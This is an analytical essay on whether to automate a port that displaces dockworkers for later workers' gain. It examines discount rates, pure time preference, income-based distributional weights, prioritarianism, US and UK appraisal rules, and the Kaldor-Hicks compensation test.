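National figures also show a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work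 at employers outside the payroll sample. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a study by Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but part of that trend may have begun earlier.

Three and a half years of payroll records cannot show what happens to these people later. The records omit anyone whom no firm in the sample hired, so they do not show whether she found a good job elsewhere, went back to university or stayed unemployed. She will have lost a few years' pay if she catches up by 30, but she could lose as much as a displaced worker if a bad start does lasting damage to her career. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new revision, that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

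Experience may also be valuable but hard to get for people who start work much later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew faster for experienced workers in occupations that depend on skills learned through practice. If firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will acquire those skills. But firms short of experienced staff would have a reason to start training people again.

### How certain the later gain is

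Whether present workers lose and later ones gain depends heavily on which groups are compared. Older telephone operators clearly lost, but the young women who came after them roughly broke even. Children of poor displaced workers may lose along with their parents, so their interests may be a reason to prevent the parents' loss rather than accept it. Where firms adopt AI and keep their experienced staff, the immediate conflict may be between those staff and people in their early twenties. An appraisal that counts "young people" as the gainers could therefore wrongly include today's 23-year-olds.

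The case for a gain is stronger for people who start work decades from now, although none of these studies measures that gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology led to continued employment and rising real wages. This is a good reason to expect later cohorts to be richer in general, and it may be the only kind of evidence available about people not yet born. But it reflects the combined effect of many inventions and investments, so it is little help in estimating how much a single automated port would add, or whether the money would go to workers, customers or the port's owners.

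There is little doubt that the dockworkers lose as a group, though the size of their loss is uncertain. It is unclear whether the later cohort gains or loses.

An appraisal can account for this without giving anyone a lower weight. If the new workers have an even chance of gaining $300 million and otherwise gain nothing, their expected gain is $150 million, which is more than the dockworkers' $100 million before any discounting. If the chance is one in four, the expected gain is $75 million, which is less. The reduction reflects doubt about whether the money will arrive, and would apply equally to an uncertain payment due next year. An analyst who has made this adjustment should not also raise the discount rate to cover the same doubt, because that would count it twice.

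## Whether a later date lowers the weight of a gain

Even if the port is certain to bring the new workers their $300 million thirty years from now, the recommendation depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value today of the later $300 million | After subtracting the dockworkers' $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 million | +$200 million |
| 2% | $166 million | +$66 million |
| 3% | $124 million | +$24 million |
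| 4% | $92 million | −$8 million |
| 7% | $39 million | −$61 million |

The plan passes only if the rate is below about 3.7 percent. Strictly, the dockworkers' total should change with the rate too. If they lose the same amount every year for 20 years, and the present value of those losses is $100 million at 3.5 percent, it would be about $115 million at 2 percent and $75 million at 7 percent. Using these totals would change the margins in the table but not whether the plan passes at each rate.

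### What goes into the rate

Economists often build the discount rate from the Ramsey equation, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher of the 1920s:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate on money or consumption, and *g* is the yearly growth in average consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal value, η, is how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly percentage by which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017) that a project has to earn more than *r* a year to be better than consuming the money now.

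Suppose δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The discount rate is then 2 percent, and the newcomers' $300 million counts as $166 million. The gain counts for less because people will be 1.8 times as rich after thirty years and an extra dollar will do less for them, not because the gain comes later. If consumption fell by 1 percent a year instead, the rate would be −1 percent and the same $300 million would count as about $406 million.

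If δ is instead 1.5 percent and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 3.5 percent and the present value of the $300 million falls to $107 million. The analyst is now giving the newcomers' wellbeing itself less weight, because an equal improvement in thirty years counts for only 64 percent as much as one today. Another analyst could reach 3.5 percent with δ at zero and η at 1.75 while weighing everyone's wellbeing equally. A reader who sees only "3.5 percent" in a report cannot tell which values the analyst used.

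Even with δ at zero, the plan fails if η is 2, because the newcomers will be so much richer that their gains are discounted at 4 percent a year. This argument rests on differences in wealth, which the equation handles crudely. Greaves points out that the standard version treats everyone alive at a given date as equally rich, so it cannot account for the fact that a dockworker may be poorer than her neighbours. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, similarly argues that the passage of time is a poor proxy for growing wealth in climate policy.

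### The case for setting δ at zero

The main argument for setting δ to zero is that one person's wellbeing should count for less than another's only if a relevant difference between them justifies it, and the date at which they live is not a relevant difference. In a passage that the quotations website Quotewise gives in modern wording, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, although our effects on later people are less certain. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

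Most of the dispute is about whether the date of a gain should affect its weight. The philosopher Simon Caney considers the factors that usually matter and argues that date isn't relevant, because being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache, where it is hard to see why the year should matter if the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same.

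The economist Tyler Cowen offers a separate argument based on the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. In Greaves's presentation of it, a woman called Sarah would have a wellbeing of 50 if she lived now and 51 if she lived a hundred years later, and nobody else would be affected. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But with δ at 1 percent, the 51 counts as about 19, so the discounted total is far lower if she lives later. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle in such cases has to give up δ. A critic might reply that a woman born a century later would not be Sarah, though freezing her as an embryo for a hundred years seems to avoid this objection.

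Broome objects to discounting later wellbeing on grounds of consistency. If the rule also applies to the past, then a death in 1900 was worse than the same death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people who follow it will foreseeably regret their decisions. Imagine a plan that reduces wellbeing by 100 units now and increases it by 150 in thirty years. With δ at 1.5 percent, the 150 counts as 96, so the official rejects the plan. Thirty years later, an official with the same values and information no longer discounts either amount and thinks the region should have gone ahead.

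This seems the weakest of the three arguments. Greaves notes that foreseeable regret is less serious than making a plan one already expects to abandon. A region's government in thirty years will also consist of different people, with their own children and loyalties, and it is not obvious that the two groups must agree to be rational.

John Quiggin's Crooked Timber post *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) argues against discounting future wellbeing, partly because members of future generations are already alive. A 15-year-old in the region today will be 45 in thirty years. With δ at 1.5 percent, a good year for her at 45 counts for 64 percent as much as a good year now for a 45-year-old dockworker, although both already live in the region.

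A dockworker's impatience may be a reason to pay her compensation early, but it does not justify using δ to count somebody else's wellbeing for less. Many people would rather have a pleasure sooner, and Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts that this matters within a single life. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a person's impatience counts along with her other preferences, however irrational it may be. But the dockworkers' gains and the newcomers' gains go to different people, and no one person has a preference between them that the government could satisfy.

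### Extinction and excessive sacrifice

Some people accept all this but still use a positive δ because there may be nobody alive to receive the later gain. In his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the risk of human extinction. This δ reflects a probability rather than a preference for earlier wellbeing. Over thirty years, it would reduce the newcomers' $300 million by about 3 percent, to $291 million, which is too small a change to decide the port case.

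A more troubling objection is that a zero δ seems to require enormous sacrifices. Ramsey himself found that his theory required a family with £500 a year to save about £300 of it. His rule was that the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment added by the last pound spent, should equal the gap between the highest possible enjoyment and the family's present enjoyment. In his illustration, the highest level is 8 units a year. A family that spends £200 enjoys 3 units, 5 below the maximum, and its last pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. Saving £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

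Seventy years later the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. He thought this was an unacceptable strain on the present generation. Greaves observes that this complaint is stronger than the familiar one that morality requires the rich to give too much to the poor, because the people who benefit from the saving would be richer than those who make the sacrifice.

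A positive δ is not the only way to avoid the result. A higher η lowers the required saving because it gives less value to the gains of richer people. Faster technical progress can also lower it. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit instead accept that later wellbeing is equally valuable, but deny that anyone has a duty to produce as much value as possible.

Economists have also used δ to deal with an infinite future. If wellbeing continues forever, two undiscounted totals may both be infinite, and then nobody can rank them. Greaves thinks perhaps the most powerful practical answer is the economist Partha Dasgupta's, that any positive δ solves the problem, even one too small to notice over thirty years.

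Arrow's worry does not apply well to the port, because he was concerned about the burden on a whole generation, and the port's loss falls on 1,000 people. A positive δ would lead the region to reject some plans that hurt dockworkers, but it would count equally against a plan paid for entirely by the port's shareholders. It would also reduce the weight given to the dockworkers' later hardship, by 26 percent in the twentieth year if δ is 1.5 percent.

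### Partiality to nearer generations

Arrow also defended δ on the ground that ordinary morality lets people care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. He thought present people could treat later generations as they treat strangers. Several authors, including Cowen and Parfit, reply that this confuses value with duty. A mother may buy her son a birthday present instead of giving the money to a charity that would do more good with it, without believing that his happiness is worth more than another child's.

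Defenders of Arrow can answer that the formula ranks what a society has most reason to do, after allowing for permissible partiality, and was never meant to measure impartial value. The disagreement is then about whether a single discounted total is a sensible way to express such permissions. It looks like a poor way in the case of the port, because a permission not to sacrifice oneself belongs to the person who would make the sacrifice, and the official who decides about the port gives up nothing. If the dockworkers are entitled to refuse, a rule that protects them would express this more directly than a lower weight on everyone born later.

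Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* gives the fullest defence of partiality between generations, which Stern described as the only ethical argument for a positive δ with some traction. On this view, which Mogensen calls discounting for kinship, people may be strongly partial to their children, somewhat less to their grandchildren, and less still to each later generation. The weight they give to a generation may therefore decline with time, which is a rough measure of how distantly related that generation is to them.

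This answers Caney's argument without denying that everyone has the same moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about other people because of his relationship to her. He doesn't think that others have a lower status or that strangers ought to share his preference.

The discount also has a limit, because only the extra concern owed to relatives declines with distance, while the concern owed to everybody remains. Parfit therefore argued that no one should count a descendant for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate δ eventually breaks this rule. At 1.5 percent a year, one person's wellbeing today counts as much as that of about 1,710 people in 500 years, and Mogensen thinks that valuing one of "us" above 1,710 living strangers would show excessive loyalty to the clan.

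The constant rate breaks the rule almost immediately when the later people are the losers' own children. Suppose a dockworker has a 13-year-old daughter. If δ is 1.5 percent, the daughter's wellbeing at 43 counts for 64 percent as much as a stranger's wellbeing today. If kinship is the reason for the discount, this is backwards, because the dockworker has more reason to care about her daughter than about the stranger. She may still put herself first, but Mogensen treats this as a permission. Parents can waive it and often do, so a government cannot assume that she would use it.

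Most of the 10,000 newcomers will not be related to any dockworker. Mogensen accepts that kinship gives a person no reason to care less about strangers because they live later. Partiality therefore leads a dockworker to give her own children more weight, but to weigh later strangers the same as present ones. A yearly discount applied to everybody would instead lower the weight of both her children and later strangers.

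Mogensen tries to recover something closer to a general δ by considering what a group has reason to do, rather than an individual. He imagines two women who can together save exactly two of three drowning people: the first woman's son, the second woman's daughter, and a stranger to both. Neither woman has a reason of her own to favour the other's child over the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. He suggests that humanity as a whole may similarly have reason to favour the next generation over later ones, since the next generation consists of its children. He leaves open what sort of group humanity is and how its reasons relate to those of its members.

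Mogensen's collective discount suits a global decision about climate better than a regional one about a port. All future people will descend from people alive now, but many of the port region's future residents may be the children of people who live elsewhere today. Mogensen also suggests that the weight on later generations should probably never fall below about 1/500, whereas under a constant discount rate it would approach zero. He therefore does not offer his view as a way to avoid excessive sacrifice.

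A few philosophers hold that nearness in time matters in its own right. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would stop the first. Lloyd takes this as evidence that duties to save people are stronger when they are closer in time, much as duties to family are stronger than duties to strangers. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also defend giving less weight to wellbeing the later it occurs, partly on grounds of equality and special duties.

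Even if the intuition about the missiles is sound, it supports very little discounting. Preferring to save the 5,000 requires a δ of only about 0.26 percent a year, which over thirty years would reduce the newcomers' weight by less than 8 percent.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether the public values later lives less. Lloyd reports a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick in which 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Yet when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Lloyd suggests that people can consistently judge two deaths equally bad and still think they have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Respondents may also have doubted that the later lives would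 be saved, in which case their answers reflect that doubt.

### Ethics or market rates

All of these arguments assume that the discount rate should come from ethics. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes a rival approach that takes it from market prices. In climate economics, Stern used a discount rate of 1.4 percent, while William Nordhaus, who relied more on people's actual behaviour, used 5 percent. According to Greaves, that gap explains almost all of their disagreement about how much to spend on preventing climate change. In the port example, the newcomers' $300 million is worth $198 million at Stern's rate and $69 million at Nordhaus's.

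One argument for market rates is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If safe investments earn 5 percent a year, $100 million invested today grows to $432 million in thirty years, so spending it on a port that yields only $300 million would be a worse use of the money. Greaves answers that this argument compares the port with another investment, while the Ramsey equation compares it with consuming the money now. A project can be better than consumption but worse than another project.

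The argument counts against automating the port only if somebody can actually make the other investment. The dockworkers' $100 million is mostly future wages, which they will spend on rent and groceries if the region cancels the plan. Later workers would have a fund only if the government created one. If it could raise $100 million in taxes and invest it for them at 5 percent, the argument would apply, and later workers would be better off without automation.

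The other argument is that a democratic government should respect the public's preferences, and that interest rates reflect how much future consumption people demand in return for giving up some today. But people who lend and borrow are mostly arranging their own finances, such as weighing a holiday now against their own retirement. We can learn little from this about how they would weigh a dockworker's wages against a stranger's. People who are not yet born also take no part in the market. Even for a single person, Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting enjoyment, since someone who can borrow and lend at 5 percent will discount money at 5 percent, whatever she thinks about later enjoyment.

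Market rates are still useful evidence of what a region gives up when it invests in one thing rather than another, but they do not determine how much the newcomers' wellbeing matters.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists who had published on discounting what rate governments should use for projects with effects over more than 100 years. They contacted 627 people in 2014 and received usable answers from 197. The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. Despite this spread, 92 percent of respondents were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent.

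The economists' answers for δ alone ranged from 0 to 8 percent. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 percent, but a minority of high answers raised the mean to 1.1 percent. Drupp and colleagues conclude that economists do not share the broad consensus for a rate at or near zero that the UN's climate panel had reported.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to 46 philosophers with relevant expertise in 2016 and 2017, and reported the results in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave numbers and only 11 recommended a discount rate. The median recommendation was 2.4 percent, and the mean was 2.27 percent, the same as the economists' mean. All but one of them would accept 2 percent, as would 77 percent of the economists.

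The two groups differ more over δ. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, reports that nine of the 14 philosophers who answered this question (64 percent) chose zero, compared with 25 percent of the economists. Lloyd quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate. Nine of 14 is a clear majority but not near unanimity, although some of the other five may have been thinking of extinction, the most common reason that respondents in both professions gave for a positive δ.

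The similar discount rates partly hide this difference. The philosophers' median for η was about 1.3 and the economists' was 1. If consumption grows by 1.6 percent a year, the economists' median forecast, each profession's medians give a rate of about 2.1 percent. Philosophers tend to discount less than economists for the later date and more for the greater wealth of future people. But these rates combine medians, and only about a fifth of respondents in either group recommended a rate equal to their own δ + η*g*.

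In their written comments, economists mostly wanted to add factors such as uncertainty, inequality, or the growing scarcity of natural goods to the equation. Philosophers more often doubted that a single formula was enough, and some preferred to speak of rights and duties. One philosopher defended a positive δ that falls to zero over a few generations, citing the Confucian idea of love that varies with closeness.

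At 2 percent, the port plan passes by $66 million. The surveys don't fully support that result, because their questions covered horizons of more than a century. Twenty of the economists mentioned declining discount rates or the length of the horizon in their comments, and someone who wants the rate to fall over time may want more than 2 percent for the first thirty years. That rate would have to exceed 3.7 percent for the plan to fail. If η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, this requires a δ above 1.7 percent, which is higher than the average answer in either profession.

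## Whether being poorer raises the weight of a loss

If an extra dollar does less good for the newcomers because they will be richer than people today, then losing a dollar does more harm to a dockworker who is poorer than most people today.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

A household on $25,000 a year that loses $1,000 may fall behind with the rent, while one on $250,000 may only have to take a cheaper holiday. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) concludes that if analysts know how much more a dollar is worth to poorer people, they can scale poorer people's gains and losses up and richer people's down until each dollar in the analysis represents the same amount of wellbeing.

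Leaving this step out has consequences. Poorer people can afford to pay less to avoid a danger, so an analyst who values safety at what each person would pay for it will recommend putting hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods, even if nobody compensates the residents. Adler's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2013) presents distributional weights, which depend on how well off a person is, as a possible remedy. The usual formula is:

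weight = (income ÷ average income)^(−η)

For someone on half the average income, a dollar counts double if η is 1 and four times if η is 2. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same, so an AI system that simply adds up dollars is using an η of 0. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) similarly argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that training software to be right as often as possible involves a value judgement, even if nobody intended one, because it gives a correct prediction the same weight for everyone.

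### The port plan with income weights

Suppose the displaced dockworkers live on 60 percent of today's average income. The newcomers earn the average income thirty years from now, which is 156 percent of today's if incomes grow 1.5 percent a year. Pure time preference is zero, and for simplicity the dockworkers lose their $100 million all at once, today.

| η | Weight on a dockworker's dollar | Weight on a newcomer's dollar | Weighted loss | Weighted gain |
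|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.64 | $167 million | $192 million |
| 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.60 | $180 million | $179 million |
| 1.4 | 2.04 | 0.54 | $204 million | $161 million |
| 2 | 2.78 | 0.41 | $278 million | $123 million |

The plan passes at η = 1 and fails at η = 1.4. The newcomers gain three times as many dollars as the displaced dockworkers lose, so the plan fails if a dockworker's dollar counts more than three times as much as a newcomer's. The newcomers are about 2.6 times as rich as the dockworkers, so a dockworker's dollar counts about 2.6^η times as much as a newcomer's, which reaches three when η is about 1.15.

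The table has no separate discount rate because the newcomers' weight already accounts for their greater wealth. At η = 1, a weight of 0.64 is equivalent to discounting at 1.5 percent a year for thirty years. An analyst who used these weights and also discounted the $300 million for growth would count the newcomers' wealth twice.

Other assumptions matter as much as η. If the dockworkers had the average income, η would have to be about 2.5 for the plan to fail. Faster growth works against the plan because it makes the newcomers richer without adding to their $300 million. At η = 1, growth above about 2 percent a year makes the plan fail.

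The formula is also only an approximation when people lose a lot. It gives the value of one more dollar at a particular income, but each dollar a person loses makes the next one more valuable. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that for large changes the weight should reflect the average value of a dollar between the old income and the new one. Suppose the dockworkers lost a quarter of their income when the port automated, falling from 60 to 45 percent of the average. At η = 1, the weight is then 1.92 instead of 1.67, and the weighted loss rises to $192 million, the same as the gain. If they fell from 80 to 60 percent, the weight is only 1.44 and the weighted loss is $144 million. An analyst who puts the workers at 60 percent of average income therefore has to specify whether that is their income before or after the loss.

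At very low incomes the formula produces very large weights. With η at 1.4, a dollar counts 25 times as much for someone on a tenth of the average income as for someone on the average, and about 630 times as much for someone on a hundredth. A few dockworkers with almost no recorded income could therefore decide the overall result. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth recommends using the formula only between a lower and an upper income threshold, because researchers know little about the value of money outside that range. It concedes that any thresholds are arbitrary and sometimes noticeably affect the result. Household income is a better measure than the worker's own pay, since a dockworker with no earnings may have a partner with a good job.

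### Whether anyone can measure η

The port plan depends on whether η is above or below 1.15, so it matters how η can be estimated. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg separate "utility-weights", which adjust for an extra dollar mattering less to a richer person, from weights that express a concern for equality. By Hammitt's account, they regard setting utility-weights as a technical problem that economists can solve. Hammitt disagrees, because every method of estimating η relies on a strong assumption about wellbeing that the data cannot confirm.

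One method estimates η from people's choices about risk. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a certain income of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000. An economist would usually infer that doubling her income does her as much good as halving it does harm, which means her η is 1. But she could make the same choice if every dollar added equally to her wellbeing and she disliked risk, so her choice doesn't show how much better one income is for her than another. To resolve this, Adler and Broome assume that people are neutral towards risks to their own wellbeing, so any caution about money must come from each extra dollar adding less to their wellbeing. This assumption is reasonable, but the woman's choices can't confirm it.

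The other methods have similar gaps. Researchers can compare income with people's ratings of their own happiness, if they assume that a step from 4 to 5 means as much as a step from 8 to 9 and means the same for everybody. They can also work backwards from tax rates, assuming that governments set taxes to maximise social welfare. But a government that taxes the rich heavily may want to favour the poor for other reasons, and its tax rates would then reflect those reasons as well as how much a dollar is worth to rich and poor people. Hammitt concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgement.

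Some values of η are more plausible than others. Very few people think that $1,000 matters as much to a millionaire as to someone who can't pay the rent, which rules out zero. But the evidence is too weak to separate 1 from 1.4 with any confidence. Analysts appraising the port would be more honest if they reported the turning point of 1.15 along with the result at their chosen η. HM Treasury calls this turning point a switching value and requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

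### Extra weight for the worse off

So far every unit of wellbeing has counted equally, whoever has it, but a prioritarian gives extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. Derek Parfit, who gave the view its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture, compared the worse off to people high on a mountain who struggle to breathe, and who would struggle just as much if nobody lived further down. Likewise, a prioritarian cares about how badly off the dockworkers are, and would care just as much if the newcomers were equally badly off.

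Hammitt writes the prioritarian weight on a person's money as a product:

weight = *g*′(*u*) × *u*′(*y*)

The first factor, *g*′(*u*), is the priority given to someone whose wellbeing is *u*. A utilitarian sets it to 1 for everybody. The second factor, *u*′(*y*), is how much wellbeing an extra dollar adds at income *y*.

Someone can be badly off even when extra money would help him little. A widowed dockworker with a paid-off house and large savings, for example, may be miserable, but an extra dollar will do little for him. A utilitarian would therefore give that dollar a low weight. A prioritarian would agree that it does little, but would give extra weight to whatever benefit it brings because he is badly off.

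At η = 1, the port plan passes because its gains are worth $192 million and the dockworkers' loss $167 million. A prioritarian would reject it if she gave the dockworkers' wellbeing at least 15 percent more weight than the newcomers'. If the newcomers' wellbeing is one and a half times as high, and she ranks the options by adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing, the dockworkers get 22 percent more weight. Their weighted loss is then $204 million, which exceeds the gains. But saying that one group's wellbeing is one and a half times another's requires a scale with a meaningful zero. As Hammitt points out, a utilitarian only has to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, while a prioritarian also has to compare how well off they are overall.

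In this case a dockworker's dollar has a weight of 2.04, the same as a utilitarian would give it with η at 1.4. The reasons for the weight differ, however, so better data on income and happiness might persuade the utilitarian to lower it, while the prioritarian could accept the same data and keep her extra 22 percent.

Utilitarians often suspect that giving priority to the worse off double-counts the fact that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. People asked to compare the two naturally think of what a dollar would buy for each, even when the question is about wellbeing. Prioritarians reply that the intuition also holds in cases that don't involve money. If two patients could get the same amount of relief, and one has suffered far more, many people would help that patient first.

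### Poor now or poor over a lifetime

A displaced worker may be poor today after decades of good pay. For example, a 55-year-old dockworker might have earned 120 percent of today's average for thirty years and then earn 60 percent of it for the last ten, which averages 105 percent over the whole career. If all the dockworkers had this history and the analyst used career income, their weighted loss at η = 1.4 would be about $93 million instead of $204 million. The plan would then pass easily, since the gain is $161 million.

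Which income to use depends on the reason for the weight. If the reason is that money is worth more to people who have little, the weight should depend on how the dockworker lives when the money is missing. Her old wages help only through what is left of them, such as savings, a pension or a house without a mortgage. Current income can miss all of these, and HM Treasury (2022) warns that it may misrepresent the living standards of students, the self-employed and people who are temporarily out of work. Of the people surveyed in 2018–19 who had been in the poorest fifth in 2010–11, 56 percent had moved up. A 20-year-old apprentice can therefore look poorer than a displaced dockworker and still have much better prospects. Scarring makes the dockworker's low income more likely to last.

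Prioritarians have a harder choice, because they need to know who is worse off, and a person can be badly off now but well off over a lifetime. Adler favours judging people by their whole lives. On that view, thirty good years partly make up for ten bad ones, and someone who was always poor has a stronger claim than the dockworker. The opposing view is that hardship matters when it happens, and memories of good wages do not relieve it. But even over a lifetime, the dockworkers are worse off than the newcomers, whose average income will be 156 percent of today's. A lifetime measure therefore reduces the dockworkers' extra weight but does not remove it.

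Age may also affect the weight. Hammitt expects older people to have smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to live. For example, $100,000 in savings supports a higher standard of living over ten years than over forty. Adjusting for age would reduce the weight given to many dockworkers' losses, whether or not they can retrain.

### Whether to leave redistribution to taxes

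Many economists accept that a dollar is worth more to the poor but still object to using weights for individual projects. They would let the region choose the projects that produce the most money, then use taxes and benefits to help the poor. Suppose the region automates the port, borrows $100 million at 3 percent and pays the dockworkers everything they lost. In thirty years the debt will be $243 million. The newcomers can repay it out of their $300 million and still be $57 million better off. Compared with that, rejecting the plan because of the weights wastes money that could have helped everyone.

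Weights can also make wasteful transfers look good. With η at 1.4, a dollar is worth 2.04 times as much to a displaced dockworker as to someone on an average income. A scheme that took a dollar from the person on an average income, lost half of it in administration and gave the rest to the dockworker would still count as a small improvement. If ordinary taxes and benefits can move the money at a lower cost, the region should use those instead.

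The reply is that the losers often don't get the money. Income taxes depend on what people earn, not on why they lost a job, and a regional government may have no power to change them. The objection is strong against someone who would reject the port plan when full payment is available. It is much weaker if the actual choice is between automating without payment and not automating.

An analyst can avoid part of the dispute by applying the weights to what people will actually lose. If the region has committed to paying the dockworkers in full, their remaining loss is zero, so its weight makes no difference. The analyst then has to weigh the cost to whoever pays. If people only hope that a later government will help, the analyst should count the full $100 million.

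The objection also has a legal version. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) notes that American regulatory statutes, such as environmental laws, generally don't aim to redistribute wealth, and that conservatives, including conservative judges, are likely to be hostile to weights that favour the poor. But those statutes don't aim at economic efficiency either, and courts seem to accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

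### American and British rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issues Circular A-4, the main guidance for US federal agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version called for discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and did not endorse distributional weights. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final November version raised the default rate from the April draft's 1.7 percent to 2 percent and kept the draft's recommendations for distributional weighting. The new weighting formula compared a group's median income with the national median and set η at 1.4.

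One of the outside experts who reviewed the draft revision later wrote, in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, that the reviewers mostly considered the changes to discounting and distributional analysis ill-advised. That is one reviewer's reading of the others' comments. In 2025 the government revoked the 2023 version and restored the 2003 one, as Hammitt noted in January 2026. American agencies therefore use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent again and have no official distributional weights.

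Britain has kept its weights but changed its discount rate. Government departments must use the Green Book when they propose significant public spending, and many English local authorities also require it. According to HM Treasury, until 2003 the Green Book's discount rate reflected what money could have earned in the private sector. The later rate of 3.5 percent came from a version of the Ramsey equation. Freeman and Groom break that rate into 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth with η at 1, and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe.

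The February 2026 edition of the Green Book has a separate formula for distributional weights. It uses the national median income and household incomes adjusted for the number of adults and children, and it sets η at 1.3. Analysts were therefore assuming that money loses value faster as income rises when they compared rich and poor people today than when they compared people today with richer people in the future. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, which makes a pound count about 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income. They also recommended cutting the growth forecast to 1.5 percent and the discount rate to 3 percent. They found that departments used the weights inconsistently, and wanted them used routinely in appraisals.

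HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut the main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The university's announcement does not list the accepted recommendations, so it is unclear whether the weights will use 1.25 or 1.3. The difference is small for the dockworkers, whose weight would be 1.89 or 1.94.

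The table applies each set of rules to the port, assuming that the median income equals the average. The official discount rates already allow for growth, so the newcomers, who have the average income of their own time, get a weight of 1.

| Guidance | Dockworkers' loss, unweighted | Dockworkers' loss, weighted | Newcomers' gain, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | $100 million | No official weights | $124 million at 3%, $39 million at 7% |
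| US, 2023 version, revoked in 2025 | $100 million | $204 million | $166 million at 2% |
| UK, until October 2026 | $100 million | $194 million | $107 million at 3.5% |
| UK, since October 2026 | $100 million | $189 million or $194 million | $124 million at 3% |

The plan fails under all three sets of rules that include weights. The Green Book requires weighted and unweighted results side by side, so a British official would see the plan pass by $24 million without weights and fail by roughly $70 million with them. An American official would see it pass at a 3 percent discount rate and fail at 7 percent, and neither result would depend on how poor the dockworkers are.

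## Claims that a weighted sum leaves out

All of these rules reduce everything that matters about a displaced dockworker to a number in a total. A higher weight makes her number bigger, but a large enough gain elsewhere still outweighs it, and then she gets nothing. Many philosophers, and some lawyers and economists, think she may have claims that don't depend on the total. For instance, somebody may owe her a payment, or she may have good reason to reject a loss that brings many other people a small gain each.

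### Payments that nobody makes

In 1846 the British parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Landowners lost and people who bought bread gained. As the economist Feldman explains, Nicholas Kaldor used this case in 1939 to show how an economist could recommend a reform without comparing one person's happiness with another's. By his test, a reform is desirable if the gainers could pay the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never make the payment. John Hicks developed the same idea that year, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test.

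The interest rate determines whether the port passes. If the region borrows at 3 percent to pay the dockworkers in full, the new workers can repay the $243 million debt and still keep $5,700 each. At 4 percent, the debt reaches $324 million, which is $24 million more than they gain.

The turning point is about 3.7 percent, the same as for the discount rate, because the same formula is used to calculate interest on a debt and to discount a future gain. If nobody actually pays, the test is therefore equivalent to an unweighted sum of dollars.

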